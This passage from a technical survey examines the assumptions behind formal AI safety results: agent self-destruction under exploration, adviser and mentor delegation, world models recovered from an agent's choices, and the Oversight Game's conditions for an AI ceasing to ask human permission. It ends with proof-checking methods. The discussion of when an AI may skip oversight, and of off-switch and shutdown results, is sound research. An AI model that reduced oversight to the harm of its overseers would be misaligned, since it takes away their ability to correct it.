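The theorem also assumes that the true environment is not a "heaven", where the agent's value can approach 1. Then, for any event, the probability is 1 that the event either happens or becomes inaccessible to a strongly asymptotically optimal agent. An event is accessible if some recognizable situation recurs infinitely often in which a fixed k-step plan would cause the event with probability above some ε > 0.

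If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent either is destroyed or ends up with no recognizable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would have to lose most of its abilities to reach it. They admit that the word would not suit a chess program. It also wouldn't suit an agent that had permanently fenced off every cliff. The event can also be any harm to people that shows up in the agent's observations.

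The main step of the proof shows that the agent must try everything again and again. Suppose a robot keeps passing an unmarked lever.

1. Assume that the robot pulls the lever only n times in its life.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical until the lever has been pulled n + 1 times, after which every reward is 1 forever.
3. The robot never makes the last pull, so its experiences are the same in both environments and it behaves the same way in both.
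4. In the second environment, one more pull would always have been worth 1, while the robot's actual value stays below 1 by some margin. The robot is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption about it.

Cohen and colleagues extend this argument to plans of any length. If each attempt at a plan has a probability of at least ε of being fatal, the chance of surviving m attempts is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which goes to zero as m grows.

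The proof depends heavily on requiring the agent to be optimal in every computable environment, including strange ones in which a lever starts to give reward only after the thousandth pull. A designer could reasonably drop that requirement. A Bayesian agent, which weighs environments by their probability, may stop exploring. In an example from the paper, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 afterwards. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the change never happening, and its discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second action at the first step raises its expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. But if it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, any further attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so it settles on the first action. It may therefore miss a permanent improvement, which means it is not asymptotically optimal.

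A weaker notion of optimality doesn't help much. If the agent's value only has to approach the best value on average over time, the same conclusion holds for events that are accessible in situations that recur with positive frequency.

### One fatal action

Suppose a single action is always fatal, and the agent tries it with probability 1/n at steps n = 2, 3, 4 and so on. Its chance of surviving to step N is

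(1/2) × (2/3) × (3/4) × … × ((N − 1)/N) = 1/N

which tends to zero. If the probability is 1/n² instead, the chance of survival is (N + 1)/(2N), which tends to one half.

| Step N | Survival with 1/n | Survival with 1/n² | Chance of any try after step N with 1/n² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.05% | 0.1% |

The last column shows that the second agent survives because its exploration dies out. If the action became harmless and very profitable after step 100, a surviving second agent would have a 99% chance of never finding out, while the first agent would be certain to find out eventually. But an agent cannot tell beforehand whether the action in its environment will become profitable or stay fatal.

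Even the 1/n schedule explores too little in some environments. If the action is available only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent with this schedule has about a 29% chance of never trying it. Cohen and colleagues make a similar point when explaining why agents that are optimal in all computable environments need more elaborate exploration.

The theorem does not bound how soon the disaster comes. If each attempt has a 1% chance of being fatal, an agent with the 1/n schedule has an 87% chance of surviving a million steps, and that chance stays above one half for about 10³⁰ steps. Someone who plans to run the agent for a year needs a bound for that year, which depends on how often the agent explores and how dangerous each attempt is.

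### An adviser in place of reversibility

Kosoy's solution is to let the agent ask for help. In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can either act or hand the decision to an adviser. The agent sees what the adviser does and what happens next. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* (Kosoy, 2017) presented an earlier version of this method.

The 2019 theorem requires that, in every state, the adviser never takes an action that reduces the reward achievable in the long run, and takes an optimal action with probability above some ε > 0. The second requirement is mild, since an adviser who acts at random can satisfy it if no action is dangerous. An agent that always delegated to such an adviser would do badly.

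The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser, and one of them is true. It regularly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether, under every remaining hypothesis, the adviser might take that action in the current state. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. Otherwise, it delegates to the adviser. In the example with the swapped actions, a single delegation is enough, because the adviser takes only the safe action.

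Kosoy proves that the agent's regret, as a fraction of the maximum reward, is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and that the number of delegations grows like (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If γ rises from 0.99 to 0.999999, the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, but the bound on regret becomes ten times smaller. The agent needs only about ten times as many delegations, so it will rarely ask for help over such a long period.

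The theorem replaces the assumption that the environment has no traps with the assumption that an adviser avoids all of them. The adviser must be safe in every state, including states that only a very capable machine would reach. The bound on regret grows faster than the number of hypotheses to the power 3/2, so multiplying the number of hypotheses by 100 multiplies the bound by more than 1,000. The agent also drops hypotheses once they become very unlikely, so there is a small chance that it drops the true one and then mistakes a fatal action for a safe one.

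Cohen and colleagues propose a similar agent, called Mentee, for all computable environments. It lets a mentor explore on its behalf, and does so more often when it expects to learn more. The probability that it defers goes to zero, and its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. In simulations on a grid with hidden traps, the mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee deferred in about 7% of steps and earned more than both its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. But the guarantee is relative to what the mentor would achieve from Mentee's current situation, so it can hold even after Mentee has fallen into a trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that poor generalization could lead the agent to destruction when it acts on its own.

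### How much the adviser has to teach

Real environments rarely present exactly the same state twice, so the agent also has to apply advice to new situations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this problem and requires the agent's total chance of catastrophe to approach the mentor's as the number of steps, T, grows. This standard is stricter than sublinear regret. If each unit of regret is a catastrophe, a regret of √T is sublinear but still means 100 catastrophes in 10,000 steps.

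They assume "local generalization", meaning that an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. With this assumption alone, if the agent's requests for help grow more slowly than T, its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 1 in the worst case, even if the mentor never causes one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where advice about one region doesn't help in the others, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but there are so many that a catastrophe becomes almost certain.

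The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this result to MDPs with traps, no resets and infinitely many states. They measure regret against a mentor who starts from the same state, so an agent that falls into a trap the mentor would have avoided pays for it at every later step. Ignoring logarithms, both the regret and the number of requests are at most proportional to

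T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. With one dimension, the agent needs 16 times as many steps to halve the bound on its average regret. With ten, it needs about 4 million times as many. The agent must also see the whole state and reliably recognize unfamiliar ones, which the paper describes as a major open problem.

### Learning safely without advice

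For cases where an adviser may not be available, *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) instead gives the agent the option to abstain, which always yields 0. Acting yields at most 1 but can lose an unlimited amount. The agent knows one situation in which acting is beneficial, and the reward changes at a bounded rate as situations become less similar to it. If situations come from a fixed distribution, a cautious agent that explores only near familiar situations achieves sublinear regret, though no algorithm can do so if all the situations are too unfamiliar. This approach works for a machine that can safely do nothing, but a surgical robot may not be able to stop safely in the middle of an operation.

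Moldovan and Abbeel point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) that most physical systems would break before they had explored enough. They therefore require the agent to explore only in ways that preserve its ability to return, rather than assuming that the environment is reversible. The agent may miss the best policy as a result.

Sometimes that loss is unavoidable. *When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) considers a controller that must be safe under every model it has not ruled out. In one example, a device may be healthy or worn. Running it at power u earns u, and if it is worn, each use also consumes θu² of a limited heat allowance d. The controller learns about the device from noisy readings, which are more informative at higher power. Until it is confident that the device is healthy, it must keep the sum of all u² below d/θ, which also limits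 how much it can learn.

Suppose d = θ = 1, the maximum power is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. The readings the heat allowance permits shift the natural log odds by at most 2 on average, which changes the odds by a factor of about 7. If the controller runs for T steps and its probability of causing damage must be at most 1/T², it needs a shift of about 2 log T, or 18 for 10,000 steps. Waiting does not help, because the heat allowance never recovers. Over 10,000 steps, a controller that treats the device as worn earns at most 100, while one that knew it was healthy would earn 10,000. Saligrama proves that every safe controller has linear regret in this example.

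The paper also shows that if the controller can repeat a safe and informative experiment, returning to the same state each time, its regret can be as low as order √(T log T). For example, a vehicle can safely learn how well its brakes work by braking as hard as possible. This condition is much weaker than requiring a communicating environment, because the environment may contain any number of traps as long as the controller can learn what it needs without approaching them.

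### When reversibility is a neutral assumption

Cohen and colleagues compare reversibility with another convenient assumption, that noise follows a normal distribution. Algorithms designed for normal noise often do only slightly worse with real noise, but algorithms designed for reversible environments may fail catastrophically in real ones. Trying several finite values of the diameter D would not reveal this, because the regret bound of Auer and colleagues becomes useless only when D is infinite. If D rises from 52 to 5,200, the bound becomes a hundred times larger but still grows more slowly than T.

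A theorem about safety should distinguish agents that cause irreversible harm from agents that do not. If the model contains no irreversible harm, a reckless agent and a careful one both count as safe and differ only in how quickly they learn. The reversibility assumption therefore cannot be neutral in such a theorem, even if its only purpose is to keep D finite.

The reversibility assumption is neutral when the question is how many games a program must play against itself to learn chess. The assumption is true in this case, because every game starts from the same position and a program that loses its queen, or the game, can set up the board again. A bound on regret then limits how many games the program will waste while it learns.

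## Assumptions that can be weakened: world models and human oversight

The guarantees for exploring agents fail without reversibility or some substitute for it. Two other results lose much less when their assumptions change. One shows that an agent that can achieve enough goals must have learned how its environment works. Two papers from 2026 extend this result to agents that act partly at random or see only part of the state. The other gives conditions under which an AI system can stop asking for permission without harming the human, and its approximate version bounds the harm when those conditions fail.

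### Reading an agent's knowledge from its choices

A world model here is a list of transition probabilities, meaning the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an outsider can recover this list by giving a capable agent goals and watching its first action. They think this could be useful for safety because some proposals for checking an agent's plans require an accurate model of the environment, which people may lack when the agent knows more than they do.

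The theorem assumes that:

- the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities that depend only on the present state and action;
- it is communicating, so the agent can always come back and try an action again;
- the agent sees the whole state and does not randomize;
- for every goal up to a certain depth, the agent succeeds with a probability of at least 1 − δ times the best that any policy could achieve.

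The number δ is the agent's failure rate. A goal is either a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the office and then the kitchen, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence. The setup has no rewards or deadlines.

Suppose the lift in the office building works with probability p and otherwise leaves the robot in the corridor. To find out what the robot knows about p, someone gives it a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways. It can flash a red light, after which the lift must work at most k times in the robot's next N attempts to use it, or flash a green light, after which the lift must work more than k times in those N attempts. The colour it chooses shows which outcome it considers more likely.

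With p = 0.7 and N = 10, the lift works at most 6 times with probability 0.35 and at most 7 times with probability 0.62. An optimal robot therefore flashes green for every k up to 6 and red from 7 onwards. It switches at the median number of successes, 7, and dividing that by N gives 0.7 as the estimate of p. A less competent robot may switch slightly too early or too late. With a failure rate of 0.5, it must switch at 6, 7 or 8.

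Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate p̂ always satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (N(1 − δ)) )

Each ride takes two subgoals and the light takes one, so N rides need a depth of n = 2N + 1. In terms of depth, the right side is √(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). Greater depth can make up for a high failure rate. With 1,000 rides, an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent gives the same bound as the optimal agent does with 100. That bound is 0.05 if p is one half.

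The bound is less helpful for rare events. If the lift works less than about 0.7% of the time, 100 rides will probably include no successes, so an optimal robot flashes red for every k. Its behavior on these goals is then the same whether the lift's chance of working is one in a thousand or zero. Checking whether the robot has learned about a rare accident would require much deeper goals.

The conference version of the paper is titled *General agents need world models* (2025). Both "need" and "contain" refer to information. The theorem shows that the agent's policy determines the transition probabilities, but does not show that the agent stores them in any particular form or plans with them.

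### Why the goals need depth

The bound is infinite for n = 1, which might only mean that the proof is too weak for such agents. Richens and colleagues rule this out with a second theorem, about an agent that is optimal for every goal concerning the next state but has no competence beyond that. Such an agent needs to identify the action most likely to succeed, but not its probability of success. If the robot's goal is to be in the office one step from now, it takes the lift whether the lift and the stairs work with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. The proof uses the extreme case in which all actions have the same effects. Every policy is then optimal for one-step goals, so the agent's choices are compatible with any value of p.

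Goal depth is therefore a substantive assumption. But the depth in the proof comes from repeating one action many times, which is a narrower skill than making long plans. Repetition matters because it makes the likely outcome depend heavily on small differences in p. A single ride is close to a coin flip whether p is 0.48 or 0.52, but over 10,000 rides the lift will almost certainly work less than half the time if p is 0.48 and more than half the time if p is 0.52.

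### Agents that randomize

Many learning algorithms produce stochastic policies, which choose between actions at random with certain probabilities. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to such agents if their failure rate is below one half. With L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the bound becomes

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N

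The limit is one half because a robot could choose its light by tossing a coin. One of the two outcomes must happen, so the robot would succeed half the time without knowing anything about the lift. A deterministic robot can't do this, so its choice carries some information at any failure rate below 1.

The table compares the two bounds for p = 0.5. An outsider who always guesses 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so a bound is informative only if it is below 0.5.

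| Failure rate | Deterministic, 100 rides | Deterministic, 10,000 rides | Stochastic, 100 rides | Stochastic, 10,000 rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.053 | 0.005 | 0.079 | 0.007 |
| 0.4 | 0.065 | 0.006 | 0.117 | 0.010 |
| 0.49 | 0.070 | 0.007 | 0.176 | 0.014 |
| 0.9 | 0.158 | 0.016 | no bound | no bound |

The error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so for competent agents determinism was mostly a tractability assumption. For agents that fail more than half the time, the proof depends on determinism.

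### Agents that see only part of the state

Richens and colleagues did not settle the case of partial observability. Cifuentes proves that the bound for stochastic agents holds unchanged even if the agent's observations give it no information about where it is.

After flashing its light, the robot can do as well as possible by moving at random. It will eventually enter the lift N times, and the number of successes has the same distribution as before. The robot loses nothing by being unable to see, because the goal doesn't reward speed. Its only real decision is which light to flash, and for that it has to know p.

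Cifuentes points out two assumptions behind this argument. First, the goals refer to the true states, so the robot can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to observations, and all states looked the same, an optimal agent would not need to know anything about the environment. Second, the robot is not penalized for taking a long time, and Cifuentes expects that adding a penalty might make the theorem false. The extension therefore removes full observability but still assumes there are no deadlines. That assumption mattered less in the original proof, because a robot that could see had a direct way back to the lift.

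*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) instead defines goals in terms of observations. The agent bets on whether some event will occur in its observations after a given sequence of actions. Different hidden environments can produce the same observations, so success at these bets does not in general reveal the hidden transition probabilities. An outsider can hope to recover only the agent's predictions about its future observations.

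Simple bets do not reveal an event's exact probability, because an agent that always bets on the likelier side makes the same bet whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi constructs two environments in which the optimal bets always agree although the probabilities differ. To estimate the probability, we can let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance λ of winning. Suppose the event has probability 0.73 and the agent is offered ten lotteries, with λ running from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1. An optimal agent bets on the event when λ is 0.65 or less and enters the lottery when λ is 0.75 or more. It chooses the event in seven of the ten cases, which gives an estimate of 0.7.

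With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average failure rate of d, the mean squared error of these estimates is at most 2d + 1/(4K²). For ten lotteries and an average failure rate of 1%, this bound is 0.0225, or a typical error of 0.15. More lotteries can reduce that only to about 0.14.

Nayebi also proves that a partially informed agent needs memory. Suppose the lift works 90% of the time if an engineer has just repaired it and 10% of the time if not, and that both cases are equally common. The corridor looks the same either way. A robot that has forgotten whether it saw the engineer wins half its bets, while one that remembers wins 90%. Relative to the robot that remembers, the forgetful one has an average failure rate of 44%. Any agent with a lower failure rate on these bets must keep a record that distinguishes the two histories. The argument applies only to distinctions that the bets test,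 so an agent can forget anything that never affects which bet is right.

"Model" means different things in these two extensions. In Cifuentes's version, the agent has to represent the true transition probabilities because the goals depend on them. In Nayebi's version, it needs only enough information to predict what it will observe. Nayebi's version seems closer to how people evaluate real systems, since neither the evaluator nor the agent usually has access to the true state.

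### Weaker demands on competence

The original theorem assumes a limit on the agent's failure rate for every goal up to depth n. Its proof needs only N goals for each transition, but a real agent may fail completely at some of them. Richens and colleagues tested this case in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee that the recovered transition probabilities would be accurate. They were still fairly accurate, and with a depth setting of 50 the average error fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as the agents' training data grew from 500 to 10,000 steps. These agents were built to learn a model and plan with it, so the experiment tests the recovery method more than the claim that other kinds of agent learn models.

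Nayebi replaces the worst-case bound with a bound on the average failure rate, and also allows stochastic policies. This weakens the conclusion, which now bounds only the average error across all transitions, and that bound no longer goes to zero as the goals get deeper. For an average failure rate of 5%, the bound is about 0.13 with 1,000 attempts and 0.06 with a million, ignoring terms of order 1/N, and it never drops below 0.05. This floor is hard to avoid because an agent could be completely wrong about 5% of the transitions and right about all the others, and deeper goals would not reduce that error.

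One can also assume competence at fewer kinds of goal. Cifuentes shows that, for deterministic agents, goals with only two alternatives are enough. For example, the goal might be for the lift either to work r times in a row or to fail 10 times in a row. With p = 0.7, an optimal robot prefers the successes for r up to 33 and the failures from 34 onwards, which places p between 0.697 and 0.701. With 34 rides, the original goals would only narrow p to a range about 0.03 wide. In general, the error shrinks roughly as (log N)/N instead of 1/√N, so the weaker assumption gives a better bound.

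The new goals are demanding in another way, however, because the agent must choose well between two goals that it will almost certainly miss. Runs of 33 successes and 10 failures each have a probability of less than one in 100,000, but the theorem measures failure relative to the best achievable probability, so the choice between them still matters. In the original version, one of the alternatives always had a probability of at least one half, so training that rewards actual success would give an agent much more reason to get those choices right.

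### When less oversight does the human no harm

*The Oversight Game* extends the off-switch game to many steps. At each step, a trained AI system proposes an action and then either carries it out ("play") or asks. At the same time, the human chooses to trust or oversee. If the AI asks and the human oversees, she can replace the action or shut the system down. Otherwise, the proposed action goes ahead.

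Let V_AI and V_H be the expected discounted total rewards of the AI and the human. The game is a Markov potential game if there is a function Φ of their two policies with the following property. Whenever one player alone changes policy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as Φ. The values can then be written as

V_AI = Φ + U_AI

V_H = Φ + U_H

where U_AI depends only on the human's policy and U_H only on the AI's. A second condition, the ask-burden assumption, is that U_H never falls when the AI switches from asking to playing in a single state. It is meant to exclude cases in which the human benefits from being asked for its own sake.

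The local alignment theorem states that, under these conditions, such a switch does not lower the human's value if it does not lower the AI's. This holds because the human's policy and therefore U_AI stay the same, so Φ changes by as much as V_AI. The human's value changes by that amount plus the change in U_H, and neither is negative.

Subtracting the two equations shows that when only the AI changes its policy, the change in U_H equals the change in V_H minus the change in V_AI. The ask-burden assumption is therefore that the human gains at least as much from the switch as the AI does, and the theorem follows immediately from this. The potential structure adds only that the difference between their gains does not depend on the human's policy.

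One of the paper's examples shows that the theorem's conclusion can hold without this structure. Suppose the game lasts one step, overseeing always means shutdown, and shutdown is worth 0 to both players. The proposed action is worth 4 to the AI and 6 to the human, and being asked lowers her payoff by 1. If she oversees with probability q, switching from asking to playing gains the AI 4q and the human 6q + 1. She gains more than the AI for every q, so the conclusion holds. But the difference between the gains is 2q + 1, which depends on her policy, so this is not a potential game. The paper presents such games as satisfying both conditions, but its algebra assumes the potential structure. In the one-step game, that structure requires the action to be worth the same to both players.

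For this theorem, the potential structure is a tractability assumption and the ask-burden assumption is the substantive one. The paper also uses the potential structure to show that the players reach an equilibrium when each learns independently. The guarantee covers only switches from asking to playing, so if an AI already plays in every state, the theorem doesn't limit how bad that is for the human.

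### Putting a number on the departure

The approximate version does without both conditions. It assumes that each player's reward at each step is a shared reward plus a private part that is never larger than κ in either direction. Over an endless game, a private part can change a player's value by at most κ/(1 − γ), so the two values differ by at most 2κ/(1 − γ). Comparing the situation before a switch with the situation after it doubles this, which gives

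change in V_H ≥ change in V_AI − 4κ/(1 − γ)

If the switch does not lower the AI's value, the human therefore loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ). By the same inequality, she gains whenever the AI gains more than this amount. *The Oversight Game* states the second result separately, for values that differ by at most some fixed amount.

In the paper's gridworld example, an unsafe action, such as walking into lava, carries a penalty of 50 for both players, while asking and overseeing each carry a penalty of 0.1. The table shows how much the human could lose if the private parts were as large as the penalty for asking, and how large κ can be before the guarantee no longer rules out a loss equal to that from one immediate step into lava.

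| γ | Largest loss if κ = 0.1 | κ at which the loss can reach 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 0.125 |
| 0.999 | 400 | 0.0125 |

At γ = 0.99, which the paper uses to train the base system, a disagreement of 0.125 per step, or 0.25% of the penalty for lava, is enough. The guarantee becomes completely empty only when κ reaches about 12.5, a quarter of the range of rewards, because the permitted loss is then as large as the difference between the best and worst possible totals. This second limit does not depend on γ.

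The worst case can occur. Suppose the switch leads permanently to a part of the environment where the private parts favour the AI and hurt the human, while asking would have led permanently to one where they favour the human and hurt the AI. The AI can then neither gain nor lose from the switch while the human loses the full 4κ/(1 − γ).

The bound on the human's loss does not grow with the number of switches. Its derivation does not assume that only one state changed, so it applies directly to the first and last policies. Suppose the AI switches from asking to playing in ten states, one after another. If it is no worse off at the end, the human has lost at most 4κ/(1 − γ) in total, whereas applying the bound to each switch separately would allow ten times that loss. The total bound also holds if the human changes her policy along the way, which the exact theorem does not allow.

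The approximate version relaxes a special case of the exact theorem rather than the full theorem. In that special case, κ = 0 and the two players have identical rewards, so whatever benefits one benefits the other. Suppose a one-step game has identical rewards except that being asked lowers the human's reward by 1. The exact theorem applies and guarantees that she loses nothing. The approximate version has to split this difference into private parts of one half each, and it allows a loss of 2.

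### The same conclusion or a known loss

Cifuentes's extension to partial observability keeps the same bound under a weaker assumption, as does replacing optimality with retargetability in the power-seeking theorems. In both cases, nobody has to find out how far a real system departs from the old assumption. The approximate version of the Oversight Game still requires that knowledge, since someone has to show that κ is small. However, an upper limit on κ is enough, and how low it must be can be calculated from the formula.

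The world-model theorem also has an explicit error term. A high failure rate increases the error, but an evaluator can reduce it by using deeper goals, as long as the agent remains competent at them. In the Oversight Game's error term, only a smaller γ or a larger gain for the AI reduces the effect of κ. Nayebi's average-case bound is in between, because greater depth removes one part of the error but not the part that comes from the average failure rate.

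Even a loose error term is more useful than none. If an analyst infers someone's goals with a slightly wrong discount factor and no limit on the size of the rewards, they can't conclude anything from the mistake being small. In the Oversight Game, by contrast, halving the disagreement between the players always halves the guaranteed bound on the loss.

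## Checking an assumption when writing or reviewing a proof

Eight years passed between the off-switch theorem and the proof that it needs only redundant observations, not full observability. Authors and reviewers can often find weaker conditions like this one much sooner if they read the proof with a single assumption in mind:

1. Mark every line of the proof that uses the assumption.
2. For each marked line, ask whether it needs the whole assumption or only something that follows from it.
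3. Write down the weakest condition that is enough for all the marked lines.
4. Look for the smallest example in which this condition fails and the conclusion is false.
5. Decide whether the systems that the authors have in mind satisfy the condition.

### A short proof, marked up

Suppose a robot moves through several rooms and receives a positive or negative reward for each step it stays on. Being off is worth 0. If staying on is best at a discount factor γ, it is also best at any higher discount factor γ′, provided the robot can switch itself off in every room. This is a simple case of Quah and Strulovici's result that a more patient agent stops later if it can stop at any time.

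Let V(s) be the highest discounted total that the robot can get from room s at γ. Let r be the reward in the first room and s₁ the room that comes next. The proof has four lines:

1. The robot can switch off in any room and being off is worth 0, so V(s) ≥ 0 for every s.
2. Staying on in the first room is best at γ, so r + γE[V(s₁)] ≥ 0.
3. If the robot keeps the same plan but discounts with γ′, each step multiplies a non-negative V by a larger number. The plan is therefore worth at least V(s) from every room s.
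4. At γ′, staying on is worth at least r + γ′E[V(s₁)]. This is at least r + γE[V(s₁)], so it is at least 0.

Only line 1 mentions the robot's freedom to switch off. Lines 3 and 4 also rely on it, but only to ensure that V is never negative. A weaker condition is therefore enough. With discount factor γ, the robot must be able to get a total discounted reward of at least 0 from every room it might enter. For example, when γ = 0.9, a room with a reward of −1 and no off switch meets this condition if it leads to a room with a reward of 2, because the total is −1 + 0.9 × 2 = 0.8.

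If the robot can run forever, line 3 also depends on the assumption that γ′ is below 1, since otherwise the totals might be infinite.

The proof also implies that any counterexample must contain a room with a negative V. Suppose the first room has a reward of 2 and leads to a room with a reward of −3, where the robot must spend one step before it shuts off. Staying on is worth 0.5 at γ = 0.5 and −0.7 at γ = 0.9, so the more patient robot shuts down. A counterexample needs at least two rooms, because with only one the sign of the total doesn't depend on γ.

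Whether the condition holds depends on the application. A delivery drone over a lake cannot safely switch itself off, so it violates the original assumption. It still satisfies the weaker condition if flying on to complete the delivery always has positive net value. If customers can cancel mid-flight, flying on may have negative net value, and the theorem no longer applies.

Marking lines works less well when no line mentions the assumption, as in the off-switch proof, where it was hidden in the notation for the human's policy. A good precaution is to write out what every quantity in the proof, and in any lemma it cites, may depend on.

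### Searching for counterexamples by computer

If you can't tell from the proof what a counterexample would look like, or if nobody has a proof yet, a computer can try thousands of small cases. The following program does this for the robot, with three to five states including "off". The robot passes through the rooms in a fixed order and then switches off.

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    choose 2, 3 or 4 rooms
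    draw each room's reward from a normal distribution with mean 0
    for exits in ("every room", "first room only"):
        for g in (0.5, 0.9):
            next = 0
            for each room from the last back to the second:
                next = reward[room] + g × next
                if exits is "every room": next = max(next, 0)
            stay[g] = reward[first room] + g × next
        if stay[0.5] > 0:
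            add 1 to tests[exits, rooms]
            if stay[0.9] < 0:
                add 1 to failures[exits, rooms]
                save the rewards
```

This family is simple enough that the conclusion's long-run failure rate can be calculated and used to check the program. If the robot can leave only from the first room, the failure rate is θ/180°, where θ is the angle between the lists of weights (1, γ, γ², …) and (1, γ′, γ′², …).

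| States, including "off" | Failures if the robot can switch off in every room | Failures if it can switch off only in the first room |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 9% |
| 4 | 0% | 13% |
| 5 | 0% | 16% |

The program will usually save counterexamples with awkward numbers. One can simplify them by removing rooms and rounding rewards as long as the conclusion still fails. The result is easy to check by hand, and it refutes the claim regardless of how the program found it.

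A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. If 10,000 tests produce no failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, but only for cases drawn in the same way. If the program had drawn rewards between 0 and 1, it would have found no failures under either rule, because V would never have been negative. Someone might then have concluded that the off switches in the later rooms didn't matter.

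A program that searches for counterexamples by drawing every transition probability from a continuous distribution will practically never draw an exact zero. Every state then leads to every other, so the sample contains no traps and the search misses every counterexample that depends on irreversible harm. To include these cases, the programmer has to set some probabilities to zero deliberately.

The number of steps a program looks ahead matters as well as size. A program that looked only 100 steps ahead would wrongly report that the endless hyperbolic agent with k = 10 chooses shutdown.

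### What a proof assistant adds

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean is the one most mathematicians use. Users of a proof assistant have to state each hypothesis, whereas many papers use phrases such as "under the usual regularity conditions" instead. Coretto (2026) argues in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* that spelling these conditions out can reveal hidden dependencies between assumptions.

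Lean can also help with the first three steps of the procedure. *The Lean mathematical library* (2019) describes a tool for mathlib, Lean's main library, that looks for unused arguments, including hypotheses that a proof never uses. If a hypothesis is unused, the theorem holds without it, and the same proof works.

Other tools look for hypotheses that are stronger than the proof requires. Mathlib expresses many assumptions as typeclasses, which are labels such as "commutative group" that stand for a bundle of properties. *Automatically Generalizing Theorems Using Typeclasses* (Best, 2022) presents a program that traces which parts of each bundle a proof uses. For example, one lemma assumed a commutative group with an order on its elements to prove that the inverse of a product is the product of the inverses. The proof never used the order, so the program suggested dropping it. A single pass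 over about 80,000 definitions and theorems produced 2,877 suggestions, some of them wrong or not very useful. Repeated passes would probably find more, since weakening one theorem can allow those that cite it to be weakened too. Typeclasses can also express the assumption that an environment has finitely many states, so a similar tool could show that a proof about MDPs doesn't use that assumption.

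Gandhi, Tadipatri and Gowers, in *Automatically Generalizing Proofs and Statements*, do something similar for particular numbers. Given a proof that √17 is irrational, their program finds that the proof uses no fact about 17 except that it is prime, and returns a proof that √p is irrational for every prime p.

The standard proof for √2 is harder to generalize because it uses the fact that every odd number has the form 2r − 1. If we replace 2 with n, the proof needs every number that isn't a multiple of n to have the form nr − 1, which is true only when n is 2. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that a mathematician would ask what the proof used this fact for. It used the fact to show that if a² is a multiple of 2, then so is a. Assuming instead that a is a multiple of n whenever a² is gives a generalization that covers every n that isn't divisible by a square larger than 1. Replacing "the robot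 can switch off anywhere" with "V is never negative" likewise replaces an assumption with the condition the proof used it to establish.

The example also shows the limit of such tools. A checker can show what one proof uses, but another proof may need less. The proof for √17 uses the fact that 17 is prime, but √6 is irrational too. Even the better condition excludes 8, although the square root of every whole number that isn't a perfect square is irrational. Best acknowledges this limit and notes that powerful automated methods often produce proofs with unnecessarily strong assumptions. Gerbscheid (2025), in *Linter for generalizing type class hypotheses*, similarly warns that a simpler tool for the current version of Lean may not find the most general version of a theorem.

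The library's conventions can also make an assumption look unnecessary. In mathlib, an infinite sum that does not converge has the value 0, and so does 1/0. The formula 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ) is true in Lean at γ = 1 because both sides are 0. An author who relied on this could drop the condition γ < 1 even for an agent whose total reward is actually infinite.

### What "checked in Lean" covers

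By 2026, researchers had formalized several results close to those in this field. *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory* (Zhang, 2025) proves in Lean that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, converges with probability 1. The proof allows each observation to depend on the one before, as happens when an agent learns while moving through an MDP.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) formalizes the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which says that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it maximized expected utility. The paper presents this as a rigorous foundation for AI alignment, but the checked proof applies only to agents that satisfy the axioms. Thornley hopes to train agents to violate one of them, completeness.

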